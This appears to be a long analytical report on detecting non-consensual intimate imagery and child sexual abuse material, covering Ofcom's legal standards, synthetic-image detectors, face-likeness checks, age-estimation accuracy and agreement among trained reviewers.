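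Mai and colleagues warn that results on proxies may not carry over to real abuse. Pictures of consenting adults are reasonable proxies for testing whether a classifier can detect nudity, but poor ones for testing whether it can judge consent, because everyone in the test set consented.

Researchers could avoid using intimate images by describing a photograph in words and varying the caption, the messages and the report. This would be cheap and fairly safe, and it would show whether a model draws sensible conclusions from the evidence it gets. Because the researchers would have written the evidence themselves, the test would not measure how often those conclusions are true of real posts.

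### Reasonable grounds to infer

Services have to make these decisions without such a test, and the law does not require them to be certain. Under the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023, a service should treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that someone committed a relevant offence by posting it, with the required state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer a defence. Ofcom, the country's communications regulator, explains how to apply this standard in its *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026). The standard is lower than the criminal standard of proof, and a service's finding against a post is not a criminal conviction of its author.

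For an intimate image of an adult, a service has to infer two things. One is that the depicted person did not consent to the disclosure. The other is that the poster either had no reasonable belief that she consented or meant to cause her alarm, distress or humiliation. Ofcom gives these examples of evidence:

- a user report suggesting that someone posted the image without consent
- accompanying material that suggests malice, such as abuse of the person shown or talk of revenge
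- accompanying material that presents the image as the product of a hack or leak

Ofcom's guidance also includes photographs that someone appears to have taken up a skirt or down a blouse without consent, the one case where the evidence is in the picture itself. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, a report is enough to infer both that the person shown did not consent and that the poster had no reasonable belief that she did.

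Ofcom is less clear about whose report counts. Its chapter on intimate images refers to "a user report", which could come from anyone. In the introduction, Ofcom warns that a third party's suspicion is not sufficient by itself and that some people report maliciously, for example to damage a competitor. The sensible reading is that a report from the depicted person is sufficient unless something contradicts it, while a third party's suspicion is only one piece of evidence.

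A service must consider the information that is relevant and reasonably available to it. For intimate images on social media, Ofcom lists the image, its title or description, and whatever a complainant provides, but not account history. A service may use further information if data protection law allows, but Ofcom does not expect it to search someone's old posts for signs of a bad break-up. The information the law expects a service to consider is therefore fairly close to what a vision-language model can already take in.

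The guidance also defines intimate images as those showing sexual acts, people using the toilet, or genitals, buttocks or breasts that are bare or covered only by underwear or see-through clothing. This does not include uncovered hair, so the photograph from the women-only wedding party would fall outside this offence no matter how many guests reported it.

Ofcom offers something closer to a formula for identifying a related offence, controlling someone's sex work for gain. It adapts a checklist that academics developed for the police, which scores an advertisement on 26 signs of exploitation. If an advertisement scores 30 points or more, a service can infer that it is illegal unless the service has evidence to the contrary. A look of unease on the person's face is worth one point, and a telephone number that appears in several advertisements is worth three. Signs in the photograph itself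 account for only 12 of the 44 possible points, so an advertisement can't reach the threshold without signs from the text or the account. Ofcom warns that independent sex workers' advertisements may show the same signs for innocent reasons. For example, an advertisement may contain spelling mistakes because the person is writing in a second language.

### Whether a repost needs a new judgment

In its 2023 draft, Ofcom proposed that services should treat each repost by a new user as a new piece of content. Clare McGlynn, a legal scholar who works on image-based abuse, objected that the harm to the person shown grows with each repost, while the latest poster's intent becomes harder to infer. She feared that a service could know an image was non-consensual and still have no duty to remove the copies. The charity Refuge and the Online Safety Act Network also argued that services should have to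 remove every intimate image they know to be non-consensual.

Ofcom, the regulator, replied in *volume 3 transparency trust and other guidance*, part of its December 2024 statement *Protecting people from illegal harms online*. It kept the rule that a repost is new content. Both the offences and the defences depend on the state of mind of the person posting. Ofcom argued that treating content as permanently illegal would catch journalists and satirists who had good reasons to repost it.

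But Ofcom changed what a service should presume about the person reposting. Whether a belief in consent is reasonable depends partly on what the person did to check, so someone who reposts an intimate image that was first shared without consent, and shows no sign of having checked, has no reasonable belief in consent. The repost is illegal and the service has to take it down. The 2026 guidance keeps this position.

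This answers McGlynn's objection in practice, if not in principle. Services still judge each copy separately, but they will nearly always reach the same conclusion. The presumption only helps once a service has grounds to think the original disclosure was non-consensual. For the first post, the service still needs evidence of that, such as a report or a revealing caption.

### One photograph with and without context

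Suppose a photograph shows an adult woman in her underwear in front of a bedroom mirror. Each row of this table pairs the same photograph with different information.

| What the system receives | What a model can infer | Result under Ofcom's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| The image alone | She is in an intimate state | No grounds to infer missing consent |
| The image and the caption "New set for subscribers" | The poster claims to be selling her own pictures | No grounds, although someone may have copied the caption too |
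| The image and the caption "This is what cheaters get" | The poster is probably someone else, and hostile | Grounds to infer missing consent |
| The image, no caption, and a report: "This is me and I never agreed to this" | The woman apparently objects | Grounds to infer missing consent, absent contrary evidence |

A service that has only the image may still remove the post if its rules forbid pictures of people in underwear. Because such a rule is about clothing, the service would also remove pictures that women had happily posted of themselves.

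Invented figures show how much context could help. Suppose, as before, that people post 1,000 intimate images, 50 of them without consent, so that flagging images by content alone has a precision of 5%. Vengeful captions accompany 10 of the 50, and also 2 of the other 950, where couples are joking. Someone claiming to be the depicted person reports 20 of the 50 and, falsely, 5 of the 950. If 4 of the 50 have both a vengeful caption and a report, and none of the 950 do, a service that flags images with either one flags 33, 26 of them correctly. Precision rises to 79%, but recall is only 52%, because the other 24 images posted without consent have neither a vengeful caption nor a report. Even a better model would need some other evidence to find them.

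To understand a vengeful caption, a model has to recognise hostility and work out that the poster is not the woman in the picture. Current models should often manage this when the wording is plain. A caption such as "she'd kill me for posting this" is harder, because it could be a confession or an affectionate joke between people who both approve.

The woman's report requires much less inference because she has supplied the missing fact about consent. The model only has to interpret her statement and check for anything that contradicts it. But it cannot easily verify that she wrote the report, since a rival who wants a performer's account closed can send the same words.

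## Whether an image is synthetic and whether it shows a real person

The woman in the last example reported "This is me and I never agreed to this". She did not say whether the picture was a photograph or AI-generated, and under the law of England and Wales she did not need to. In the podcast by DiResta and colleagues, Redmiles distinguishes "Is this media fake?" from "Is this media of me?" and says that her field usually asks the first. A synthetic image may show a real woman or someone who never existed, so finding that an image is fake does not settle whether it shows a real person.

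### Detectors, provenance records and watermarks

A detector is a classifier trained on photographs and generated images to tell them apart. Qiwei and colleagues describe how the clues detectors rely on have changed as generators changed. Most current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Some detectors run an image back through a diffusion model and measure how closely the model reconstructs it, because these models tend to reconstruct generated images more closely than photographs. Others look for regular patterns that the noise removal leaves behind. Many recent detectors start from a large general-purpose vision model and learn which of its features distinguish the two kinds of image.

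A provenance record is a signed history attached to the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. When a compatible camera or editing program creates or changes an image, it adds a statement of what it did and signs that statement together with a hash of the pixels. Unlike a perceptual hash, this hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so anyone can check whether the image has been altered since it was signed.

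Watermarks are embedded in the pixels, so they generally survive ordinary processing such as cropping better than an attached record does. Reading a watermark such as Google's SynthID requires a matching detector.

| Method | What a positive result establishes | What a negative result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | The image is probably synthetic | The image is somewhat more likely to be a photograph |
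| Provenance record | The named software signed this exact file, with this history | Almost nothing, since many cameras and programs add no record and platforms may not keep it |
| Watermark | A particular developer's model made or altered the image | Only that this developer's watermark is not readable in it |

Of these, only a provenance record from a camera gives positive evidence that an image is a photograph. The record does not establish who is in the photograph or what that person agreed to.

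### Accuracy on unfamiliar images

Records and watermarks work only if the software's maker cooperates, so for many images a service has only a detector. New generators appear constantly, so a detector is most useful if it also works on generators its developers never saw.

*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best recent results. Its detector reached a mean AUC of 97.4 on 14 generators absent from its training data. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen synthetic image a higher score than a randomly chosen photograph. It is expressed here as a percentage, so 50 is chance. The lowest scores were about 90, on Adobe's Firefly and a recent OpenAI generator. AUC measures only how well a detector ranks images, but a service also has to choose the score above which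 it treats an image as synthetic. A threshold that suits familiar generators may not suit a new one, even if the ranking is still good.

The same researchers show that a developer's own tests can be misleading. They trained four versions of the detector, and all scored at least 99.4 on images from the same source as the training data. On an independent collection, the scores ranged from 79.9 to 97.2. The researchers had also used that collection to select the best version, which inflates the top score. Detectors showed the same weakness in other tests. In *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), several older detectors scored only 61% to 62% across unfamiliar test sets, while one built on a general vision-language model reached about 87%. *SciFigDetect* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a detector trained on one generator's scientific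 figures fell from 97.6% to 28.4% on another generator's figures.

Images that have circulated online are even harder to classify. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 systems on 600 AI-generated or edited images that people had shared, mostly in connection with news events, and 638 photographs of similar subjects. Balanced accuracy is the average of a system's accuracy on synthetic images and on photographs, so guessing gives 50%.

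| System | Synthetic images caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors (mean of 10) | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Vision-language models specialised in detection (mean of 6) | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| General-purpose vision-language models (mean of 8) | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best single model | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |

B-Free, a visual detector from 2025, appears in both studies. Its mean AUC was 93.3 in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' comparison. Its balanced accuracy averaged 86.9% on eight earlier test sets but was 66.6% here. The visual detectors' AUC fell too, so moving the threshold would not have solved the problem.

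None of these images was chosen for being intimate, so it is hard to say whether detectors would do better or worse on NCII. The general-purpose models' lead might shrink, because they did well partly by reading the text and visible watermarks around a picture. When Yu and colleagues cropped these away, the models caught 12.8 percentage points fewer of the affected images. The models also used facts about public events. For example, one rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire on the grounds that the sign had survived. A model would have no such facts to use for a picture of a private person's bedroom.

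Edited photographs are a particular worry because NCII often starts from an ordinary picture. Yu and colleagues compared 20 edited images with their originals, and in 17 of the pairs most systems classified both versions as real. But some edits were small, such as the removal of two parked vehicles from a street. Replacing someone's clothing changes more of the picture and may be easier to detect.

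Suppose that Gemini did as well on intimate images, and that 100 out of 1,000 were synthetic. It would flag 60 of those and about 14 of the 900 photographs, so a flag would raise the probability that an image is synthetic from 10% to about 81%. Of the 926 images it did not flag, 40 would be synthetic, so the absence of a flag would lower the probability only to 4.3%.

### What a label does for the person shown

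Qiwei and colleagues argue that even a perfect detector would address the wrong problem. They put the argument in a table, slightly reworded here.

| | With consent | Without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Artistic nudity that someone makes with AI to express herself | Synthetic NCII |
| Authentic | Consensual pornography | NCII made with a camera |

A detector identifies whether an image is synthetic, but whether the image is harmful depends on whether it shows a real person. The researchers distinguish harm to viewers, who may believe something false, from harm to the person shown, whose likeness someone has used in a way she did not agree to. A fake video of a politician can cause both harms. A sexual fake harms the person shown even when everyone knows it is fake.

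To find out what the research field works on, one review searched for papers on detecting or watermarking synthetic media published between 2020 and 2025. It narrowed 965 results to 379 from leading venues or with many citations, took the 100 most cited, and removed irrelevant ones such as papers on finding tumours. Of the remaining 39, 34 never mention non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), five mention it in passing, and none presents a method designed for it. The search terms included "detection" and "watermark", which explains why the papers were about authenticity, but not why none was designed for what may be the most common harmful use of the technology. Ranking by citations favours older work, so the review could easily have missed recent papers that do address NCII.

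An "AI-generated" label leaves the picture where it is. Forums that host sexual fakes often label them as fakes already, and Meta's Oversight Board has rejected labelling as a remedy in a case of this kind. Qiwei and colleagues also describe three ways in which authenticity tools could make things worse:

- If a platform's rules favour labelling over removal, someone who openly declares a picture synthetic may escape any penalty for posting it.
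- A finding that a picture is authentic tells everyone that a woman's private photograph is real, when she might otherwise have let people doubt it.
- People who collect such pictures could use detectors to pick out the real ones and harass the women in them.

The researchers argue that these things could happen, but they do not measure how often they do. They ask others to study the effects of labels before platforms use them on NCII. Labels may also help the people depicted. A teacher whose pupils are sharing a fake image of her may badly want proof that it is fake, and Qiwei and colleagues accept that depicted people need some way to defend themselves. They propose keeping the classifier's result out of public view and using it as an internal signal that a possible case needs careful handling. The platform could then give the teacher the finding without leaving the picture up under a label.

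They answer three broader objections. The first is that this is a matter for lawmakers, and they reply that legislation takes years while generators change in weeks. The second is that technical protections are too easy to defeat. They concede that none is perfect, but argue that even a modest obstacle would deter the teenagers and ex-partners who account for much of the abuse and have little technical skill. The third is that academic careers do not reward work on such an uncomfortable subject, and they reply that research on algorithmic fairness was also marginal a decade ago.

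The table shows that synthetic status and consent are different properties, but synthetic status can still be evidence about consent. Many people sell or share intimate photographs of themselves, while presumably far fewer publish synthetic ones that show their own recognisable face. If so, a moderator who learns that a sexual image of a real woman is synthetic should be more suspicious that she did not agree to it. This inference depends on knowing that she is real, which the detector cannot establish.

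### Where synthetic status matters

The law sometimes depends on whether the person shown exists. Mai and colleagues compare England and Wales with the United States, where federal law on this point comes from the Supreme Court's 2002 decision in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* and the PROTECT Act, which Congress passed in response in 2003.

| Synthetic image | England and Wales | US federal law |
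|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic, of a child who does not exist | Illegal to make or share if indecent | Illegal to make or share if obscene |
| Cartoon or drawing of a child who does not exist | Illegal if it meets a separate test for "prohibited images" | Illegal to make or share if obscene |
| Intimate, of a real adult who did not consent, and shared | Illegal | Illegal |
| Intimate, of a real adult who did not consent, and never shared | Illegal to make | No federal offence |
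| Explicit, of an adult who does not exist | Not NCII | Not NCII |

In England and Wales, the 1978 Act covers photorealistic images of children as well as photographs, because Parliament extended it to "pseudo-photographs". According to Mai and colleagues, the American federal law on possession covers obscene images, images of an identifiable child, and images indistinguishable from one of a real child. The last category seems hard to reconcile with the 2002 decision if the image shows no real child.

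Investigators urgently need to know whether an image is synthetic, because a photograph of abuse shows a real child who may still be in danger. For them, the worst error is to dismiss a photograph as synthetic. In Yu and colleagues' test, Gemini wrongly flagged about one in 64 photographs as synthetic, and the visual detectors flagged about one in nine on average. Those were mostly news photographs, but error rates anywhere near these on abuse images would be far too high for investigators to close a case on a detector's result alone. Even if a detector correctly identifies an image as synthetic, a child may have been harmed, because someone may have made the image by altering a photograph of a real child.

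Whether an image is synthetic also affects how police look for the person responsible. *Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk and colleagues, 2026) works through invented cases, mostly about adults. In one, a man secretly films himself with his partner and posts the video after she leaves him. She recognises the flat and his tattoos, so she knows who made it. If he had generated the video from her public photographs, almost anyone could be a suspect, and the video would contain little to connect it with him. Police who already suspect him may find new evidence on his devices, such as the software and the photographs he started from. Mai and colleagues add that a watermark can show which model made an image found on a seized device. This helps to distinguish someone who created the image from someone who downloaded it.

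### Measuring likeness

To test whether two pictures show the same person, face recognition software converts each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Developers train the software so that pictures of one person get similar lists. A common measure of similarity between two lists **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

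The cosine similarity between two faces' lists of numbers equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The operator sets a threshold, and the system treats any higher score as a match. With a low threshold, the system matches strangers who look alike, and with a high one, it fails to match photos of the same person taken in different light.

False matches also become more likely as the reference list grows. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons (an invented rate), and that errors are independent. Comparing a face with photographs of 200 other people, such as the passengers on a flight, then carries about a 1 in 500 risk of a false match. Comparing it with a million other people would produce ten false matches on average, and almost certainly at least one.

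Software can determine whether an image shows the same woman as a given photograph far more reliably than whether it shows any real person. To check for any real person, an operator would need pictures of everyone, and nearly every invented face would match somebody. A woman looking for fakes of herself can supply a photograph to compare against, but she then has to trust a search service with her face.

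### Comparing the face supplied with the face produced

Image-editing services are well placed to test for likeness because they have both the picture a user supplied and the one their model produced. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), a technical note from the research group AI Forensics, proposes comparing the two. One model measures how similar the faces are, and another checks whether the output is sexualised. The software flags the output only if it is sexualised and the face is still recognisable.

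The proposal followed a live experiment in which AI Forensics put its own image-editing demos on a large platform for sharing AI models (*Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). The demos returned an error message instead of an image, and the researchers logged what users had asked for. In a week they collected 1,081 distinct requests in 33 languages. A vision-language model classified the requests, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

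Of these requests, 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (roughly 650) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in the supplied picture, and 95% of the people targeted were women. The target was a minor in 6.7% of the sexual requests. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable person, and Bouchaud and Faddoul report that 96% of the NCII requests were about people who are not public figures.

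Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised the demos for sexual use. That may hold for similar demos on that platform, but the figure is weak evidence about image editing in general, since people who want to remove a background can use many other tools. They also say they do not know how many of the people in the supplied pictures were real. The 96% therefore includes an unknown number of AI-generated faces, and perhaps some users who had uploaded pictures of themselves.

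The proposed check has the same limitations. To avoid harming anyone, the researchers used an AI-generated woman when they tested nine image-editing models, and seven complied with a request to undress her. A face comparison could flag all seven outputs, although none of them was NCII, because she does not exist. It would also flag an adult who edited her own photograph. The check establishes that the edit preserved a likeness, but the service has to presume that the person is real and did not consent. That may be sensible for a free demo with anonymous users, but it means accepting the risk of wrongly flagging some images in order to miss fewer abusive ones.

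Bouchaud and Faddoul call their method a reasonable first filter but say its similarity threshold is arbitrary. They also used it to audit other people's demos automatically and found several that could undress the person in a picture. AI Forensics used a language model to review the code of popular demos. It found evidence that 3% moderated outputs and no evidence that any moderated inputs.

### When there is no photograph to compare

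A user can also name someone in a prompt or use a model already trained on that person's pictures, so the service has no supplied face to compare. Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest adding a list of celebrities, which is feasible because their photographs are public, but the list would not protect most of the people in the experiment.

A celebrity list would help more on some sites than on others. *From Celebrities to Anyone*, cited by Mai and colleagues, found that non-celebrities made up 55.8% of targets on the board it examined, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Public figures are few, so each can face a high risk even if they make up a small share of all targets. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They connected 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men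 with sexual deepfakes. Most of these connections were pages or search records that carried a member's name. They found manipulated images still online for eight members, all women.

Resemblance can also arise by accident. Redmiles notes that a model trained on many pictures of one celebrity may produce an image that closely resembles her in response to a generic prompt. Mai and colleagues describe a study of six systems for generating synthetic faces, in which some generated faces scored above a similarity threshold when compared with real people in the training data. When people reviewed these matches, they disagreed about whether some of the faces were alike, and some of the pictures had no visible face. A score above the threshold was therefore weak evidence that a system had reproduced a real person.

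Face recognition does not work if the face is hidden, although someone who knows the person may still recognise her. Forensic examiners can instead use tattoos, skin marks and the pattern of veins in a hand. Mai and colleagues could not establish whether anyone has studied these features in synthetic images. An image generator may well make them up, so a missing birthmark would not show that the picture is of someone else.

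People's judgments of identity can differ from computed similarity scores even when the face is clear. Mai and colleagues cite evidence that the two diverge, though the test images did not come from modern generators. Redmiles says there has been almost no research on how well face recognition works on generated pictures, whose pixel statistics differ from those of photographs. She also points out that face recognition was built for places like borders, where an officer needs to be sure of someone's identity. For NCII, the question is closer to whether a reasonable person would recognise the woman depicted. The woman herself, a close friend and a follower who has seen only her profile picture might all answer differently.

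Redmiles's team measures human recognition with a task from psychology. Participants see a picture and give the person's name or an identifying detail, such as a film role, and the researchers account for whether participants know the person in real life. The results can serve as a standard for the software. But Redmiles doubts that anyone will find a satisfactory mathematical definition of likeness. People recognise Albert Einstein in a cartoon, and a sexual cartoon of a real woman may harm her too, but its similarity score could easily be too low to count as a match if the scoring was designed for photographs.

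### Safeguards in image generators

Developers have legal reasons to try anyway. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems designed to make NCII, planned to start on 2 December. The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making NCII, according to Bouchaud and Semenzin, but this leaves open what counts as reasonable.

In July 2026 Redmiles described the findings of a forthcoming report on such safeguards, which she was preparing with the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit. Most of the protections her team found were filters that companies put on their own products. These filters check the prompt before the model runs or the picture afterwards, and both kinds usually rely on AI models that make mistakes. Developers can also try to change the generator, for example by removing certain kinds of images from its training data,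 but Redmiles says none of these methods works very well yet. They are weakest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Her team found no mention of providers monitoring how people use such models.

There is some evidence that ordinary filters help. *Grok’d*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), observes that abuse of ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana has been far less visible than abuse of Grok. ChatGPT filters unsafe prompts and marks its images as AI-generated, while Nano Banana prohibits explicit content and adds watermarks. However, Grok also published its results on a social network, where researchers could count them. Abuse of a private chatbot would be less visible even if it were just as common.

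Better evidence would have to come from the developers, who can test their filters and see what gets through. Redmiles's team found very little published information on how well the safeguards work. When the researchers asked providers what they were trying to prevent, the answers were often unclear, including about what counts as a likeness.

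## Whether the person shown is a minor

The law on photographs depends mostly on a person's chronological age, which a birth certificate can prove. A moderator who has only the picture can judge only apparent age, which is how old the person looks to a particular viewer or program. For people in their late teens and early twenties, one of these ages is often under eighteen when the other is not.

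A service that decides someone in an intimate image is under eighteen must report the image as well as remove it. In the United Kingdom, Ofcom explains, a service must report any CSAM it detects to the National Crime Agency unless someone has already done so. American platforms, Mai and colleagues note, must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. A mistake about age can therefore expose an innocent person to a criminal accusation.

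### How software estimates age

Developers train a neural network to estimate age using photographs of faces labelled with each person's true age. Its estimate for a new photograph is in effect the typical age of people in the training data who looked similar. Even very good software will therefore overestimate the age of someone who looks older than she is.

A developer can also train a classifier to answer only whether a person is above a certain age. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, done for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) found that these classifiers did no better than software that estimated an age and compared it with the limit.

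### Thresholds of 18 and 25

Suppose an estimator is unbiased, so that its errors average zero, and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 years. About two thirds of its estimates are then within 3 years of the truth. If a person's true age is *a* and the threshold is *T*, the probability that the software judges her to be under the threshold is

Φ((*T* − *a*) / 3),

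where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations from the mean. For a 22-year-old and a threshold of 18, this is Φ(−1.33), or about 9%. For a 16-year-old it is Φ(0.67), or about 75%, so the software judges the other 25% of 16-year-olds to be adults.

| True age | Error | Threshold of 18 | Threshold of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Judged an adult | 25% | 0.1% |
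| 17 | Judged an adult | 37% | 0.4% |
| 19 | Judged a minor | 37% | 98% |
| 22 | Judged a minor | 9% | 84% |
| 30 | Judged a minor | Almost never | 5% |

An age threshold of 25 works well in a shop that sells alcohol because staff can ask anyone who looks younger for identification, and a 22-year-old who shows it can still buy a drink. The person in an uploaded photograph usually isn't there to show identification, and the uploader may be someone else. Without a second check, a service that uses a threshold of 25 treats most 22-year-olds as children.

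The share of flags that are correct also depends on the proportion of minors among the images. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 intimate images show 22-year-olds and 10 show 16-year-olds. At a threshold of 18, the software flags about 90 of the adults and 7 or 8 of the minors, so about 8% of its flags are correct. At a threshold of 25, it flags nearly all of the minors but also about 833 adults, so only about 1% of its flags are correct.

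### Results of official tests

The NIST evaluation is open to any developer. By August 2025 it had results for 33 algorithms, which Hanaoka and colleagues ran on millions of photographs from American visa applications, border crossings, immigration offices and arrests. One of their measures is mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true age. It would be 2.4 years for the invented estimator above. For people aged 18 to 24, the lowest error was 1.9 years on mugshots, 2.2 on immigration office portraits, 2.4 on border photographs and 2.6 on visa photographs. The highest, on visa photographs, was 10.5 years.

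An average error does not show how often the software overestimates a minor's age by several years, so Hanaoka and colleagues also measured how many people of each age it estimated to be 25 or over. They call these false positives because they are testing whether someone is old enough, but a service looking for CSAM would count them as false negatives. The table shows the results for immigration office portraits beside those of the invented estimator.

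| True age | Invented estimator | Best algorithm | Median algorithm | Worst algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 24.6% |
| 15 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 2.9% | 33.6% |
| 16 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 4.7% | 44.4% |
| 17 | 0.4% | 1.9% | 7.8% | 52.2% |

Even the best algorithms missed far more minors than the normal distribution predicts. Regula's algorithm had a mean absolute error of 2.2 years on these portraits, slightly better than the invented estimator, but it judged 1.2% of 16-year-olds to be 25 or over, about nine times as many as the invented estimator would. It may tend to overestimate teenagers' ages, or large errors may be more common than in a normal distribution. In either case, a developer who calculated the risk to minors from the average error alone would badly underestimate it.

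Error rates also differ between groups. Of the 33 algorithms, 30 were more likely to judge girls aged 14 to 17 to be 25 or over than boys of the same age. Region of birth can make an even larger difference. An algorithm from Innovatrics, which had the lowest error on mugshots, judged about 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa to be 25 or over, compared with 1.4% of those born in East Asia and 2% of East African boys. A service that relied on it would be much more likely to mistake an East African girl for an adult.

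These tests give no error rates by skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues chose not to estimate skin tone from the photographs, partly for technical reasons and partly because age estimation software may respond to many other facial features. They use region of birth as a rough proxy for ethnicity, so their results cannot show whether error rates differ by skin tone among people born in the same region.

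Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that, in the results of 15 May 2026, average errors and the gaps between demographic groups were falling among the newest age estimation algorithms. The lowest rate of wrongly judging someone to be 25 or over was 1.7%, give or take a percentage point.

### Photographs unlike those in the tests

All of these results come from ordinary photographs of faces, most of them taken under controlled conditions. The exception is the border photographs, which an officer takes with a webcam. According to NIST, they are often poorly lit and show heads turned away from the camera. These problems raised the error of one Yoti algorithm from 3.3 years on office portraits to 4.3 on border photographs. In an intimate image, the face may be in shadow, behind a phone or outside the frame. Age estimation probably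 works less well on such images, but the official tests do not measure how much less.

Mai and colleagues mention adult nudity and innocuous content involving children as proxies that researchers use for CSAM. Adult nudity contains no minors and the innocuous content contains no abuse, so software could do well on both and still fail on material that contains both minors and abuse.

Information from outside the picture can make the age estimate more accurate. NIST retested some algorithms after giving them an earlier photograph of the same person and the person's age when it was taken. The mean absolute error of an Idemia algorithm fell from 3.02 years to 1.99, and the other four algorithms listed also improved. A service might have such a photograph on the person's own account, but it would first have to establish that both pictures show the same person.

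### How well trained reviewers agree

Human reviewers make the final decision in the organisations that compile lists of known CSAM. *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?* (Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou, 2026), a Delft University of Technology study, tested how much such reviewers agree. An expert from the Dutch National Police had already classified 2,031 images and videos. Two more police experts, who classify such material daily, then put each item into one of three categories. Most of their disagreements were over whether an item was CSAM or "other".

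For the first 1,000 items, the two reviewers could not see anyone else's decision. For the remaining 1,031, they could see earlier ones. The study reports both their raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

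| | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier decisions hidden | 89.4% | 0.67 |
| Earlier decisions visible | 97.1% | 0.89 |

The first row implies a chance agreement of about 68%, which is high because most items fell into the same category. The reviewers therefore achieved about two thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance. When decisions were hidden, they agreed more on videos (0.81) than on images (0.60), perhaps because videos contain more information.

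Seeing earlier decisions may have helped the reviewers notice things they would have missed, or they may have followed those decisions. Rottier and colleagues suspect this following happened to some extent, since one reviewer agreed slightly more often when voting third than second. The two conditions also used different items, so the second set may have been easier.

When reviewers could see earlier decisions, at least one of the three still disagreed on 8.4% of the files. Rottier and colleagues discuss this figure as if it were a false positive rate, but some of the disputed files may have been CSAM that a reviewer missed. Agreement doesn't prove that the reviewers were right either, because the study treated three matching votes as the truth and had no dates of birth to check them against.

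These figures measure agreement on a legal category, not on age, but age was one of the main reasons for disagreement. When the researchers discussed 49 disputed items with the two reviewers, age came up 20 times. Low resolution and differences in ethnicity made age harder to judge. One reviewer relied on tooth development, another on the skin. If they suspected that someone was a minor but were not certain, they chose "other", though they did not all require the same degree of certainty. They also had little time for each item. One reported reviewing 120,000 images the day before.

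Medical knowledge helps mainly with younger children. One interviewee from a hotline, an organisation that takes public reports of CSAM, said reviewers' basic training covers typical rates of physical maturation. But people reach puberty and finish growing at different ages, and a doctor with only a photograph cannot reliably tell a fully developed 17-year-old from a 20-year-old.

Of the five organisations in the study that keep lists, one avoids the hardest cases by accepting only material showing severe abuse of real children under 13. This keeps its list small, but its reviewers don't have to tell 17-year-olds from 19-year-olds. Another requires several reviews when the material is ambiguous, especially if the person appears to be 14 or older. A third switched from three reviewers to two after finding that the third reviewer added little.

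### How a service should infer age

The Dutch reviewers held back when they were unsure, but Ofcom expects services to act on less certainty, describing the bar for inferring a CSAM offence as relatively low. A service should consider the person's appearance and any context, such as the caption and comments. If there is no hard evidence of her age and a reasonable person would assume from her appearance that she is under 18, the service should treat her as under 18. It may therefore remove and report a picture of an adult who looks 16.

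When appearance leaves the matter unclear, a service may have grounds to infer that she is under 18 if:

- an age check indicates that she is
- she says in a report that she is, or that she was when someone posted the image
- her account information indicates it, unless she has used the service for more than 18 years
- someone else says so in a report, unless an age check indicates that she is an adult or she has said herself that she was 18 or over at the time

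Ofcom does not treat a third party's suspicion as enough by itself to establish that an adult didn't consent to an intimate image, but a third party's statement that the person shown is a minor can be enough, although Ofcom encourages services to check with the person shown where they can. Ofcom also lists account information among the things a service should consider when the person may be a minor, but not for adult images. The greater harm to a child may justify the difference, but the rule also makes it easier for someone to get an adult performer's pictures removed by falsely reporting that she is 17, unless an age check is on record.

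Account information describes the account holder, who may not be the person in the picture. Ofcom also warns that examining this information to determine someone's age is likely to be a very significant interference with privacy.

### Family and medical photographs

Most parents have photographs of their small children without clothes on, and some send a doctor a picture of a rash. The child's age is obvious in these pictures, so a better age estimator would not help classify them. A service that flagged every image containing both nudity and a child would flag them even if its nudity detector and age estimator both worked correctly.

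Under the law that Ofcom explains, a photograph of a child is illegal if it is indecent. "Indecent" has no special legal meaning here and refers to "recognised standards of propriety", so someone has to make a social judgment as well as a factual one. Ofcom describes no defence for parents or doctors, so a service following its guidance has to decide whether a photograph taken by a parent or doctor is indecent.

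Trained reviewers do not always agree on why a picture was taken. In the Delft discussions, a picture's composition and apparent intent came up 17 times, almost as often as age. The reviewers recognised that a parent might have taken some of the disputed pictures innocently. Clinical photographs are similarly hard to judge, because their purpose depends on who asked for them and who received them. A model might infer the purpose from an accompanying message to a doctor, but the same picture could later reach someone who wants it for another reason.

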